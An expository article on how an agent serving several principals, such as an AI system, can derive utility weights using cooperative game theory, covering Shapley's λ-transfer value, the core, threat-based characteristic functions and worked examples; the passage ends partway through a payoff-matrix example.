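# Choosing utility weights for several principals: Shapley's λ-transfer value and the inner core

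## Why an agent with several principals needs weights, and the game theory used to find them

An agent that acts for several people has to trade their interests off against one another. The agent may be a trustee, a public body or an AI system, and the people or groups whose interests it serves are its *principals*. The standard proposal writes each principal's interests as a utility, a number u_i that is higher the better an outcome is for principal i, and has the agent choose the outcome with the largest weighted sum

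Σ λ_i·u_i = λ_1·u_1 + λ_2·u_2 + … + λ_n·u_n.

The λ's are the weights, one number per principal. Only their ratios matter, since doubling all of them doesn't change the agent's choice. The formula works with any weights, so someone has to choose them. Cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together and how they might share it, offers two rules for choosing them: Lloyd Shapley's λ-transfer value and the inner core. Both derive the weights from what each group of principals could get without the others.

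AI developers already set such weights, often without deciding to. Many tune their models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a single reward function to everyone's comparisons, and the model is trained to score well on it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weights then depend on who happens to be in the pool of labellers, and leaves open who ought to set them. RLHF can also give strong preferences too little weight. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) considers a population in which 70% mildly prefer answer A to answer B and 30% strongly prefer B. Suppose A is worth 1 unit more than B to the majority and 10 units less to the minority. The average gain from choosing A is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so an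 equal-weight sum favours B. But each comparison records only which answer a person chose, so the strength of the minority's preference barely affects the result. A wins about 51% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward function favours A.

### Efficiency leaves the weights open

Requiring an agent to pick an efficient outcome, as it surely should, rules out almost no choice of weights. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no feasible alternative is better for one principal without being worse for another.

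With two principals, each outcome can be plotted as a point (u_1, u_2). Suppose the agent can reach any point with non-negative utilities and u_1² + u_2² ≤ 100, which is a quarter of a disc. The efficient outcomes lie on the curved edge from (10, 0) to (0, 10). For any pair of weights, the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and larger sums give parallel lines further out. The largest feasible sum is on the line that just touches the curved edge, called the supporting line. One can also start from an outcome and find the weights that make it the best feasible point, called its *supporting weights*. For example, the line that touches the edge at (6, 8) is 3u_1 + 4u_2 = 50, so its supporting weights are 3 and 4.

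| Weights (λ_1, λ_2) | Outcome with the largest weighted sum |
|---|---|
| (4, 3) | (8, 6) |
| (1, 1) | (7.07, 7.07) |
| (3, 4) | (6, 8) |
| (1, 10) | (1.00, 9.95) |

The same construction works whenever the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Pick an efficient outcome x. The points that are better for both principals fill the quadrant above and to the right of x, and the feasible set cannot enter that quadrant. Two convex sets that do not overlap have a line between them, and here the line has to pass through x. It cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut into the quadrant, so neither of its two coefficients is negative, and these coefficients are the supporting weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves the result for a machine that serves two players: a policy is Pareto optimal if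 and only if some pair of non-negative weights makes it the best policy. (Critch counts a policy as optimal if no other is strictly better for both players, which is why a weight of zero can occur.)

Lotteries make the set of achievable expected utilities convex. Critch lets the machine draw a random number before it starts and use it to choose which policy to follow permanently, so it can achieve any mixture of two policies. Without lotteries, an efficient outcome may not maximize any weighted sum of utilities. Suppose the only outcomes are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). The middle one is efficient, but no weights select it, because its weighted sum is 4(λ_1 + λ_2) and the other two average 5(λ_1 + λ_2), so at least one of them has a higher sum. If the agent can toss a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), each principal can expect 5, and (4, 4) is no longer efficient.

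So choosing weights is nearly equivalent to choosing a point on the efficient edge. Efficiency gives no reason to choose (3, 4) over (1, 10).

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, from *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), is a separate argument for the weighted sum that also leaves the weights open. Harsanyi assumed that the group, like each member, ranks lotteries by their expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. The indifference condition means that the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities. Expected utility means that the utility of a fifty-fifty lottery must be exactly halfway between the utilities of its two prizes. A function with both properties is a weighted sum plus a constant. The weights need not even be positive without a further condition, that the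 group sides with any member who prefers one prospect when nobody else objects. Harsanyi held that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much factual information about the individuals one has.

Critch found a limit to the theorem. When principals disagree about how the world works and the machine keeps observing new things, an efficient policy generally cannot keep the weights fixed. It has to give more weight to whichever principal's beliefs better predicted what the machine saw. If the principals share the same beliefs, the weights can stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The game theory that follows assumes shared beliefs.

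### Weights and units

A weight of 3 has no meaning until the unit of utility is fixed. In the standard theory, from von Neumann and Morgenstern, a utility function represents one person's choices among lotteries. Multiplying the function by ten or adding five to it leaves those choices unchanged. If the second principal in the quarter-disc example starts reporting utility in units a tenth of the size, 8 becomes 80. An agent that adds the two reported numbers with equal weights then maximises u_1 + 10u_2 in the old units. It picks (1.00, 9.95), as the last row of the table shows, so the second principal gets nearly everything even though nobody's preferences have changed.

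A plain sum therefore has weights too. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study an AI agent that maximises the unweighted total of its principals' payoffs. They note that this loses no generality, because any weights can be folded into the reward scales. That is correct, and it means that whoever sets the reward scales also sets the weights.

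Saying that a unit of utility for one person matches a unit for another is an *interpersonal comparison* of utility. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) distinguishes comparisons of levels (is Ann better off than Bob?) from comparisons of differences (would Ann gain more than Bob from a spare concert ticket?). A weighted sum needs only differences, since adding a constant to someone's utility never changes which outcome has the largest sum. A rule that always favours the worst-off person needs levels. Many economists have held that both kinds of comparison are meaningless because nobody has direct access to another person's mind. Harsanyi thought they exaggerated. He argued that people make such comparisons all the time from what they know of each other's tastes and circumstances, and that being often wrong doesn't make these judgements meaningless. He conceded that some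 cases are hard, such as judging the pleasure other people say they take in an art form one doesn't enjoy.

Other proposals either measure the unit of utility or stipulate it. Because human perception has limited accuracy, Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) use the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit. *APPA* (2026), a method for training one language model on the feedback of several groups, keeps every group's reward between 0 and 1 and then gives extra weight to groups the model has so far served badly. The 0-to-1 scale allows the rewards to be added, but it can give a group with little at stake the same range as a group with a great deal at stake.

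In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967), Shapley argued that bargaining itself makes utility differences comparable between people, because bargainers must decide how badly they want a thing as well as what they want. On this view, the strategic situation determines the weights, so one must first describe that situation as a game to find them.

### Two kinds of game

Each principal is a player, and a *coalition* is any non-empty group of players, including a single player and the full group N. An *NTU game* (non-transferable utility) V specifies, for each coalition S, the set V(S) of utility combinations its members can reach by themselves. In the special case of a *TU game* (transferable utility), each coalition has one total, v(S), that its members can divide as they like.

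Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, give an example in which the feasible payoffs depend on whether players can pay each other. Three voters choose between x and y by majority. Voters 1 and 2 each get 10 from x and 0 from y, while voter 3 gets 0 from x and 15 from y. If they can pay each other, and a unit of money is worth one unit of utility to each of them, this is a TU game. The whole group can get 20, as can voters 1 and 2 together. Either of them with voter 3 can get 15, and a single voter can guarantee only 0. The payoff (5, 5, 10) is then feasible, because the group can pick x and voters 1 and 2 can each pay 5 to voter 3. If the rules forbid payments, the only feasible payoffs are (10, 10, 0), (0, 0, 15) and lotteries between them.

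The TU description assumes that players can pass around something like money, and that each player's utility rises with it at a constant rate, however much the player already has. The principals of an AI system will often have no such currency, which is why the rules in this field start from NTU games. Transferability is also different from comparability. Shubik (1966), in *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money*, separates the two from each other and from the related question of whether utility is measurable. In Kaneko and Wooders's account, v(S) only describes which payoffs are feasible for S, and any comparison between persons enters with the rule used to choose among those payoffs.

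### The core and the Shapley value

The two rules for finding weights build on two older ideas about how to divide the proceeds of a TU game, the core and the Shapley value. In *Cooperative Games*, Serrano (2007) presents the core as a prediction of what players would agree to if they could form any group, and the Shapley value as a recommendation of what they should get.

The *core* is the set of feasible outcomes that no coalition can replace with something better for all its members. In a TU game this means that the payoffs x_i add up to v(N) and that the members of every coalition S together receive at least v(S).

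The *Shapley value*, φ, pays each player the average of what they add, over all the orders in which the players could join. For player i in a game with n players,

φ_i(v) = Σ [(|S| − 1)!·(n − |S|)! / n!] · [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that contains i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The last bracket is what i adds by completing S. The factorials count the orders in which this happens: (|S| − 1)! ways to arrange the players who came before i, and (n − |S|)! ways to arrange those who come after, out of n! orders in all.

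Shapley proved in 1953 that only this division meets four conditions. It pays out exactly v(N), pays players the same if they add the same to every coalition, and pays nothing to a player who adds nothing. When two games are added together, it pays each player the sum of what they get in the two. Serrano sees little ethical content in that last condition, which mostly keeps the mathematics simple. Young showed in 1985 that this division is still the only one that qualifies if the last two conditions are replaced by the requirement that a player whose contributions are the same in two games gets the same pay in both.

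The two ideas give different results in a small example. Three players can earn 12 if all of them cooperate, any two can also earn 12, and a player alone earns 0. In any order of joining, the first player adds 0, the second adds 12 and the third adds 0. Each player comes second in two of the six orders, so each player's average contribution is 24/6 = 4. The formula gives the same average, because a player completes two pairs, each with a factor of 1/6 and a gain of 12, which makes 2 + 2, and the terms for the player alone and for the full group are zero. The Shapley value is therefore (4, 4, 4).

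The core is empty. For an outcome to be in it, each pair of players must together get at least 12. Adding the three requirements counts each player twice, so the payoffs would have to total at least 18, but only 12 is available. At (4, 4, 4), any two players have 8 between them and could leave to take 6 each. The excluded player could then offer one of them 7 to switch, keeping 5 for itself. Serrano uses the same game, scaled down so that a winning coalition earns 1, and interprets an empty core as a sign of strong instability, because any proposal is open to attack by some coalition.

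The core's size depends on how much the full group gains by staying together. If all three together could earn 18 while pairs still earned 12, the core would be the single point (6, 6, 6). At 24, it would contain every division that gives nobody more than 12, leaving many divisions to choose from. The Shapley value always selects exactly one division, regardless of whether a coalition would rather leave.

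### From weights to a game, and back

Weights connect these ideas to NTU games. Given a positive weight λ_i for each player, Aumann (1983), in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, defines a TU game v_λ by

v_λ(S) = the largest value of Σ λ_i·x_i over all x in V(S),

with the sum running over the members of S. This *λ-weighted game* treats the players as if they could exchange utility at the rates the weights imply. Aumann calls the λ's *comparison weights*, because their job is to convert each player's utility to a common scale.

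For the voters who cannot pay each other, the λ-weighted game at weights (1, 1, 1) has the same totals as the game with money: 20 for the full group and for voters 1 and 2, 15 for either of them with voter 3, and 0 for a single voter. Its Shapley value is (7.5, 7.5, 5). The voters cannot reach that without money, because the only way to get a total of 20 is to choose x for certain, which leaves voter 3 with nothing. At weights (1, 1, 2), voter 3's 15 counts as 30, so a pair that includes voter 3 is worth more than voters 1 and 2 together. The weights thus affect what counts as a fair share, which the players may or may not be able to achieve.

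Comparison weights are different from *bargaining weights*, which give some players a larger share of a surplus. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) conflates the two, interpreting the weights in a sum of utilities as each individual's bargaining power. This is understandable, since a higher weight does move the outcome in a principal's favour on a curved frontier. But suppose two players split 10 units of transferable utility, with the stronger bargainer getting 7 and the weaker getting 3. The supporting weights at (7, 3) are (1, 1), the same as at (5, 5), because the frontier is a straight line. Measuring a player's utility in smaller units also changes their comparison weight but not their bargaining strength.

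Setting up v_λ already requires weights, so the weights and the solution must be found together. *The Harsanyi Value* (Hart, 1994) describes the usual procedure. One assumes that some set of weights makes the players' utilities comparable, solves the game on that assumption, and then requires that the same weights support the resulting outcome. The solution also doesn't depend on the units in which utility is measured. If a player's utility numbers grow tenfold, the matching weight shrinks tenfold, so λ_i·x_i and the real outcome stay the same.

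The weights can be chosen for fairness or stability. Shapley accepted an outcome only if some weights make it both efficient and equitable. In the λ-transfer value, "equitable" means that each player's weighted utility equals their Shapley value in v_λ. Weights are stable if no coalition could raise its weighted total by leaving, and the inner core is the set of outcomes for which such weights exist.

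## Writing down what each group of principals could achieve alone

Shapley's rule and the inner core both start from the sets V(S), the payoffs each coalition S could reach without the other principals. Whoever writes down these sets largely determines the result, because equally reasonable accounts of what the same principals could achieve apart can give them very different weights.

### Players and their fallbacks

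Someone must first decide who counts as a player. A hospital's patients could enter the game as one player, as a few groups or as thousands of individuals, and the choice affects what they get. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives the example of a glove market in which a left and a right glove together bring in $1 and a single glove is worthless. With one owner of a left glove and two owners of a right glove, the Shapley value gives the left-glove owner about 67 cents and the other two about 17 cents each. If the two right-glove owners form a cartel and enter as one player, the game has two players who need each other, and each gets 50 cents. The cartel therefore raises its members' joint share from about 33 cents to 50.

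Merging can also reduce the players' combined share. If three players can earn $1 only when all of them take part, the Shapley value gives each 33 cents. If two of them merge, their combined share falls from 67 cents to 50. The list of players should therefore reflect who can act as a unit, such as who can sign or refuse a contract. A listed player who adds nothing to any coalition still gets nothing from the Shapley value, however much the agent's choices affect that player's life.

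Each player also needs a fallback, given by V(S) when S contains only that player. Suppose two players can share 10 units of transferable utility if they cooperate. If each would get 0 alone, the Shapley value gives each of them 5. If player 1 could get 4 alone, only the remaining 6 is a gain from cooperation, and splitting it equally gives 7 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. Game theorists usually shift each player's utility scale so that the fallback is 0. The shift is harmless if they subtract the same number from that player's payoff in every coalition, but a payoff of 0 then means the player does no better than alone, which may still be a good outcome.

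### What the outsiders do

If some farmers leave a cooperative and take their own crops, what they can eat doesn't depend on what the remaining members do. Such coalitions are called *orthogonal*, and most of cooperative game theory assumes them, as Salamanca (2018) notes in *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information*. The assumption fails if the remaining members can still help or hurt those who left, for instance by draining a shared river. V(S) then depends on a guess about how the outsiders will behave.

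The most cautious guess goes back to Robert Aumann in 1959. A combination of payoffs belongs to V(S) if the members of S have a joint plan that guarantees each of them at least that much, whatever the outsiders do. Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi (2024), in *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games*, set out this version and its main rivals for players who can pay each other. (The λ in their title has nothing to do with comparison weights.)

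| Assumption | What the coalition can count on |
|---|---|
| Worst case, coalition commits first (α) | The best total it can guarantee before seeing what the outsiders do |
| Worst case, coalition responds (β) | The total from its best response to the outsiders' most damaging plan |
| Separate best replies (γ) | Its total when the coalition and each single outsider all do the best they can, given what the others do |
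| Joint best reply (δ) | The same, with the outsiders acting as one bloc |
| Coalition moves first | The best total it can get when the outsiders see its plan and then reply in their own interest |

This choice can determine whether the core is empty. In an example from the same paper, two players each choose a level of activity, a_1 and a_2, between 0 and 1. Player 1 gets a_1·(1 − a_1 − 2a_2) and player 2 gets a_2·(1 − a_2 − 2a_1), so each player's activity harms the other. The most they can get together is 1/4, with one player at 1/2 and the other at 0. On the worst-case assumption, a player who leaves expects the other to choose 1, and the best response is to choose 0 and get 0. The core then contains every split of the 1/4 that gives neither player a negative share. If the player who leaves moves first instead, that player chooses 1/2, the other's best reply is 0, and the player who left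 gets the full 1/4. Either player could do this, and no split gives both of them 1/4, so the core is empty.

When a coalition expects gentler treatment from the outsiders, it can generally gain more by leaving, so fewer outcomes are safe from a coalition's departure. Chakrabarti and colleagues report that if the outsiders always have exactly one stable set of replies, the first-mover core lies inside the γ-core, which lies inside the β-core, which lies inside the α-core.

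The worst that outsiders can do to a coalition depends on which reactions the model allows. In *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core*, Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis (2025) compare a coalition that fears only feasible reactions with one that also fears reactions the outsiders lack the resources to carry out. The first coalition sees less danger in leaving, so the core under that assumption is smaller, and it can be empty even in a trading economy of three people. They define an intermediate version and prove that, under broad conditions, its core contains at least one outcome.

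### Threats that also hurt the threatener

The worst case assumes that outsiders will do any amount of damage, however much they hurt themselves. Shapley warned that v(S) is then "too pessimistic" unless the worst threats do almost no harm to the threateners. For games where they do more harm than that, he recommended Harsanyi's modified characteristic function, which counts a threat only to the extent that it hurts the target more than the threatener.

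To compute it, let the coalition S play against everyone else, with each side acting as one player. S tries to make its own total exceed the outsiders' total by as much as possible, and the outsiders try to prevent this:

d(S) = max over S's plans, min over the outsiders' plans, of [total for S − total for the outsiders].

The two sides don't have to fight, because they can settle and share v(N). If each side gets what the fight would have left it plus half of the gain from settling, S receives

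v(S) = ½·[v(N) + d(S)].

Two players can share 10 units if they agree, and each gets 0 if they part. Player 1 can also attack, in which case player 1 loses 2 units and player 2 loses 6. An attack puts player 1 ahead by −2 − (−6) = 4, so d is 4 for player 1, who gets ½·(10 + 4) = 7. If parting were the only alternative to agreement, player 1 would get 5.

| Assumption | v for player 1 alone | v for player 2 alone | Shapley value |
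|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0 | −6 | (8, 2) |
| Harsanyi's modified function | 7 | 3 | (7, 3) |
| Best reply | 0 | 0 | (5, 5) |

Once talks have failed, attacking isn't player 1's best reply, because it would only lower player 1's payoff by 2. If the attack lowered both players' payoffs equally, Harsanyi's function would also give (5, 5), while the worst case would still give (8, 2).

Kohlberg and Neyman (2015), in *The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games*, use the same idea for any number of players. With three players, player 1 gets

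v(N)/3 + ⅓·[d_1 − ½·(d_2 + d_3)],

where d_i is player i's advantage against the other two. An example in *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) has a joint total of 4 and advantages of 2, −4 and −4. The formula gives player 1 10/3 and the other two 1/3 each.

*Hodge theoretic reward allocation for generalized cooperative games on graphs* (2021) summarises another argument for this division, based on axioms. Kohlberg and Neyman showed that it is the only division that meets close relatives of Shapley's four conditions and an additional condition, "balanced threats". This requires that if there is nothing to share and no coalition has an advantage over the rest, everyone gets 0.

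When utility is not transferable, Kohlberg and Neyman multiply each player's payoff by the comparison weight λ_i before taking the difference. The strength of a threat therefore depends on the weights. An attack that greatly reduces player 2's utility is a weak threat if player 2's weight is small. So no fixed list of sets V(S) can represent threats that also hurt those who carry them out, and one has to recompute the λ-weighted game from the players' possible plans for each set of weights.

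The trouble with Harsanyi's function is that it rewards players for being able to do harm. In the example, player 1 gains half a unit for each extra unit of damage it could inflict without further loss to itself, even though the attack never happens. A principal could therefore gain by acquiring a weapon it never uses. The threat is also hard to believe, because player 1 would lose by carrying it out. John Nash, whose two-player theory Harsanyi extended, dealt with this by assuming that players declare their threats in advance and must carry them out if talks fail. That assumption is reasonable for bargainers who can bind themselves, but it doesn't make their demands fair.

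The worst-case assumption doesn't help, because it gives player 1 even more. Assuming best replies removes the reward for this kind of threat but requires some new choices. There may be several stable sets of replies to choose from, and with three or more players one must also specify whether the outsiders act together or separately. Best replies still seem the better default for an agent that is supposed to serve all its principals, because if the ability to sabotage the others raised a principal's payoff, every principal would have a reason to prepare sabotage.

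### What leaving a shared AI system could mean

Principals who control an AI system together may never have settled what happens if some of them leave. Those who leave might withdraw their consent, money or data, or run another system. Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, share a system worth 12 to them in total, and they can divide this amount as they like.

| What leaving means | What smaller coalitions get | Shapley value (A, B, C) |
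|---|---|---|
| Any hospital can withdraw consent, which shuts the system down for all | 0 for every coalition | (4, 4, 4) |
| Hospitals that leave take their data and money, and only A and B together have enough for a system of their own | 6 for A and B together, 0 for the rest | (5, 5, 2) |
| The same, but C can also buy a commercial system worth 6 to it | 6 for A and B together and for any coalition with C, 0 for A or B alone | (3, 3, 6) |

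The hospitals want the same things in every row, so C's payoff moves from 2 to 6 only because the exit terms and the outside market differ. Exit terms are partly set by contract, so principals who plan to derive weights from V(S) would do well to agree on those terms first.

The effect of withdrawing also depends on when it happens. A hospital that withholds its records before training deprives the others of whatever the system would have learned from them. If it leaves afterwards, the trained model still works, and the others lose little unless they have promised to retrain it without those records. Money a principal has already spent on training gives it no leverage either, unless the contract provides for a refund. The system may also still affect a principal that has left. A district that pulls out of a city's AI traffic control still gets the traffic that the system sends its way, so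 its V(S) depends on how the remaining districts run the system. Each V(S) is measured in the principals' own utilities, so a principal who misreports those utilities also distorts V(S).

### Lotteries, free disposal and bounds

Both rules also require the sets V(S) to meet certain conditions, and Ju and Vidal-Puga list the usual ones in *Decentralized multilateral bargaining*. Each V(S) should be convex, which lotteries ensure. It should be *comprehensive*, meaning that a coalition that can reach some payoffs can also reach any lower ones. It should include its boundary and be bounded above, so that the maximum in the definition of v_λ(S) exists. Two separate coalitions that merge should still be able to do whatever they could do apart. Finally, the boundary should have no level stretches, where one player could gain without anyone else losing, because the supporting weights there can include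 a zero.

Lotteries and free disposal leave the λ-weighted game unchanged when all weights are positive. A lottery's weighted sum is an average of the sums for its prizes, so it can't exceed the best of them, and throwing utility away only lowers the sum. Lotteries do change which outcomes the full group can reach, and so whether it can deliver the payoffs a rule specifies. When players have private information, though, letting them discard utility can change their incentives to tell the truth, as Salamanca points out.

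### Game A

Roth (1980), in *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, used games of the following kind to argue that both Shapley's and Harsanyi's rules can give counter-intuitive results. In Game A, a rescaled version, three players have three plans, which pay (6, 6, 0), (3, 0, 9) and (0, 3, 9). The two players whom a plan pays can carry it out by themselves, and so can all three together. All three can also choose among the plans by lottery. A single player gets 0. With free disposal, the sets are:

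| Coalition | Payoffs it can reach |
|---|---|
| Any single player | x_i ≤ 0 |
| Players 1 and 2 | x_1 ≤ 6, x_2 ≤ 6 |
| Players 1 and 3 | x_1 ≤ 3, x_3 ≤ 9 |
| Players 2 and 3 | x_2 ≤ 3, x_3 ≤ 9 |
| All three | Anything no higher than some lottery over the three plans |

Salamanca (2018), in *A Comparison of NTU Values in a Cooperative Game with Incomplete Information*, derives such a game from the players' decisions. Players 1 and 2 together get 50 each with probability 4/5 and 40 each otherwise, so each can expect 48. If either of them joins player 3 instead, the partner can expect 88r and player 3 can expect 96 − 88r, where r is a number between 0 and ½ that limits how much player 3 can offer a partner. At r = 3/11, these amounts are 24 and 72. If the players make their agreements before anyone learns private information, dividing all the payoffs by 8 gives Game A.

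The core of Game A is the single outcome (6, 6, 0). Suppose the full group picks the three plans with probabilities p, q and r, in the order above. Player 1 then expects 6p + 3q and player 2 expects 6p + 3r. Unless p = 1, both amounts are below 6, and players 1 and 2 can both do better by leaving and carrying out their own plan. So only (6, 6, 0) can be in the core. It is safe from every coalition, because player 3 can offer a partner only 3, and no lottery gives player 1 or player 2 more than 6. (Free disposal adds wasteful variants such as (6, 5, 0), which no coalition can improve on for *all* its members. Requiring efficiency removes them.)

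Player 3 therefore gets nothing in the core, despite taking part in two of the three plans and receiving 9 in each. Player 3 would accept less than 9 to attract a partner, but cannot transfer the difference to that partner.

### Game B

Game B is the banker game, which Guillermo Owen published in 1972. Players 1 and 2 alone can reach any non-negative payoffs with x_1 + 4·x_2 ≤ 100, such as (100, 0), (20, 20) or (0, 25). At the limit, player 1 gives up four units for each unit player 2 gains. All three players together can reach any non-negative payoffs that add up to at most 100, such as (50, 50, 0). Every other coalition gets 0.

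de Clippel (2002), in *Values for Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information*, describes the situation behind these numbers. Two players produce a surplus that they cannot share freely, and the banker removes this obstacle without adding any real surplus. Ju and Vidal-Puga have an example of the same shape, in which one player owns coffee beans, another water and the third sugar. The beans and the water are enough to make coffee, but the owner of the beans prefers it sweet. The first two players alone face the limit 2x_1 + x_2 ≤ 1, and with the sugar all three face x_1 + x_2 + x_3 ≤ 1.

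Game B needs the condition that payoffs be non-negative before free disposal. Without it, player 2 could accept a loss of 10 so that player 1 gained 40, and they could reach (140, −10). Their total of 130 would exceed what all three players can get together. Larger losses would produce larger totals, so v_λ for players 1 and 2 would have no maximum at equal weights.

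## Computing the λ-transfer value

Lloyd Shapley presented his rule at a colloquium in Aix-en-Provence in July 1967 and published it in 1969. He thought comparisons of utility between people could properly come out of the analysis, as a "nonbasic, derivative concept", but he did not want to start from them. So nobody has to decide in advance how many units of Bob's utility one unit of Ann's is worth. Solving the game produces an exchange rate, even though the sets V(S) do not contain one.

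Bargainers compare utilities for two purposes, according to Shapley. They want to know which plan yields the most in total, and they want to know whether the gains are fairly shared. Nothing stops them from using a different scale for each purpose. Ann could count a unit of her utility as worth a lot when she argues for the plan she likes, and as worth very little when the group adds up what she has already received. Shapley's rule excludes this, because the same scaling factors have to serve both purposes. In symbols, x is a λ-transfer value if the full group can reach it and there are positive weights λ such that

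λ_i·x_i = φ_i(v_λ) for every player i.

The utilities have to measure how strongly people want things, because Shapley showed that rankings of outcomes alone are not enough for a bargaining theory. For example, suppose two players with fallbacks of 0 share one unit, so the frontier is x_1 + x_2 = 1. Replacing x_1 by x_1² and x_2 by 1 − (1 − x_2)² preserves both players' rankings of the possible shares, and the new numbers still add up to 1 along the frontier. The two games have the same frontier and fallbacks, so a rule that uses only rankings has to pick the same pair of numbers in both. If it picks (0.5, 0.5), that pair in the second game is about (0.71, 0.29) in the old numbers, so the division changes even though the rankings do not. The only efficient outcomes that avoid this contradiction give everything to one player.

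John Harsanyi published an extension of the Shapley value to NTU games in 1963, before Shapley published his own. Harsanyi's rule is more complicated, and Salamanca describes Shapley's as a simplification of it.

### The procedure

The definition doesn't say how to find λ, but it does give a test for any λ one cares to try:

1. Guess a positive weight λ_i for each player.
2. For every coalition S, find v_λ(S), the largest weighted sum that S can reach.
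3. Compute the Shapley value of this TU game, φ(v_λ).
4. Divide each φ_i by λ_i, which converts it back into player i's own units.
5. Check whether the full group can reach these payoffs with some plan or lottery. If it can, they are a λ-transfer value. If not, change λ and return to step 2.

Shapley called the weights hypothetical exchange rates. Steps 2 and 3 assume that players can transfer utility at those rates, and step 5 accepts the result only if the full group can achieve it without transfers. The procedure has no such check for smaller coalitions, so their totals v_λ(S) include any gains from transfers they cannot make. This affects the answers in both Game A and Game B.

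Step 5 needs no separate test for efficiency. The components of the Shapley value sum to v_λ(N), so the payoffs from step 4 have a weighted sum of v_λ(N), the largest the full group can reach. If these payoffs are feasible, they are therefore efficient.

The payoffs also give each player at least what that player could get alone, under one of the usual conditions on V. The condition is that coalitions that merge can still do whatever they could do apart. Without it, the Shapley value can leave a player with less, as Greco, Malizia and colleagues (2014) note in *Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints*. With it, player i adds at least v_λ({i}) to any coalition, and the Shapley value is an average of these contributions, so it is at least v_λ({i}) too. This argument covers only single players, and a pair may still receive less than it could get by leaving.

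If a guess fails, we can correct the weights by comparing the Shapley payoffs from step 4 with the outcome that has the largest weighted sum at the current weights. Both have the same weighted sum, so some players get less from that outcome than their Shapley payoff and others get more. Raising the weight of a player who gets less moves the best outcome in that player's favour and usually lowers their Shapley payoff, measured in their own units. Aumann compares the weights to prices and the Shapley payoffs to demand, so this correction is like raising the price of a good in short supply. With two players, the search is easy because there is only one ratio to adjust. With more players, each correction changes everyone's Shapley payoff, and repeated corrections need not converge.

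Every guess takes a lot of computation when there are many players. Step 2 requires a maximisation for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions in a game with n players, which is 7 for 3 players, 1,023 for 10 and more than a million for 20. Each maximisation is simple if S chooses from a short list of plans, since lotteries never raise v_λ(S). Estimating the Shapley value from a random sample of joining orders, instead of all n!, also saves work, but the test in step 5 is then only approximate.

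In Kohlberg and Neyman's version, which covers threats that also hurt whoever carries them out, step 2 instead involves solving a contest between each coalition and its opponents. Solving the contest for S also solves it for S's opponents, so each guess requires only 2ⁿ⁻¹ problems, but each problem is harder.

Only step 3 of the recipe is specific to the Shapley value. Myerson points out in *Fictitious-Transfer Solutions in Cooperative Game Theory* that the same fictitious transfers extend any solution for TU games to games without transferable utility. Using the core in step 3 leads to the inner core.

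### Two players

Suppose two players get 0 each unless they cooperate. Together they can reach any payoffs up to the curve x_2 = 12 − x_1², with x_1 at least 0. Set λ_2 = 1 and call player 1's weight r. The weighted sum r·x_1 + 12 − x_1² is largest at x_1 = r/2, where it equals 12 + r²/4. Each player alone gets 0, so the Shapley value splits this total equally. The table shows four guesses for r.

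| Weights (λ_1, λ_2) | Outcome with the largest weighted sum | v_λ(N) | Payoffs owed (step 4) | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 11.75) | 12.25 | (6.125, 6.125) | No |
| (2, 1) | (1, 11) | 13 | (3.25, 6.5) | No |
| (4, 1) | (2, 8) | 16 | (2, 8) | Yes |
| (6, 1) | (3, 3) | 21 | (1.75, 10.5) | No |

At weights (2, 1), player 1 is owed 3.25 but gets only 1 from the best outcome, so player 1's weight should rise. At (6, 1), player 1 is owed 1.75 but gets 3, so the weight should fall. At weights (r, 1), the amount player 1 is owed equals the amount player 1 gets when 6/r + r/8 = r/2, which gives r = 4. The λ-transfer value is therefore (2, 8), with weights in the ratio 4 to 1.

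At (2, 8), player 1 can gain a small amount only if player 2 gives up about four times as much. The weights use this rate of exchange, and in weighted units each player gets 8. Player 2's larger raw payoff therefore doesn't mean that the rule favours player 2.

John Nash's solution to the two-player bargaining problem gives the same outcome. It picks the feasible outcome with the largest product of the players' gains over their fallbacks. Here the product is x_1·(12 − x_1²), which peaks at x_1 = 2 with a value of 16. The two methods agree because the slope of the frontier equals the ratio of the gains where the product is largest. In *Classical Cooperative Theory II*, Hart interprets the slope as the weights that make the outcome efficient and the ratio as the weights that make it equal, so the two sets of weights coincide at the Nash solution. Kohlberg and Neyman note that the λ-transfer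 method also agrees with Nash's theory when the players can choose threats.

Changing a player's unit of utility changes the weights but not the outcome. Suppose player 2 reports utility in units a tenth of the size. The frontier becomes x_2 = 120 − 10x_1², and the same calculation gives (2, 80) with weights of 40 to 1. Player 1 still gets 2, and player 2's 80 new units equal the 8 old units from before.

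*Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (2021) applies the method to a game with threats. Each player has three actions, and the payoffs are:

| | Player 2: first | Player 2: second | Player 2: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: first | (2, 2) | (−2, 4) | (−6, 6) |
| Player 1: second | (4, −2) | (0, 0) | (−4, 2) |
| Player 1: third | (6, −6) | (2, −4) | (−2, −2) |

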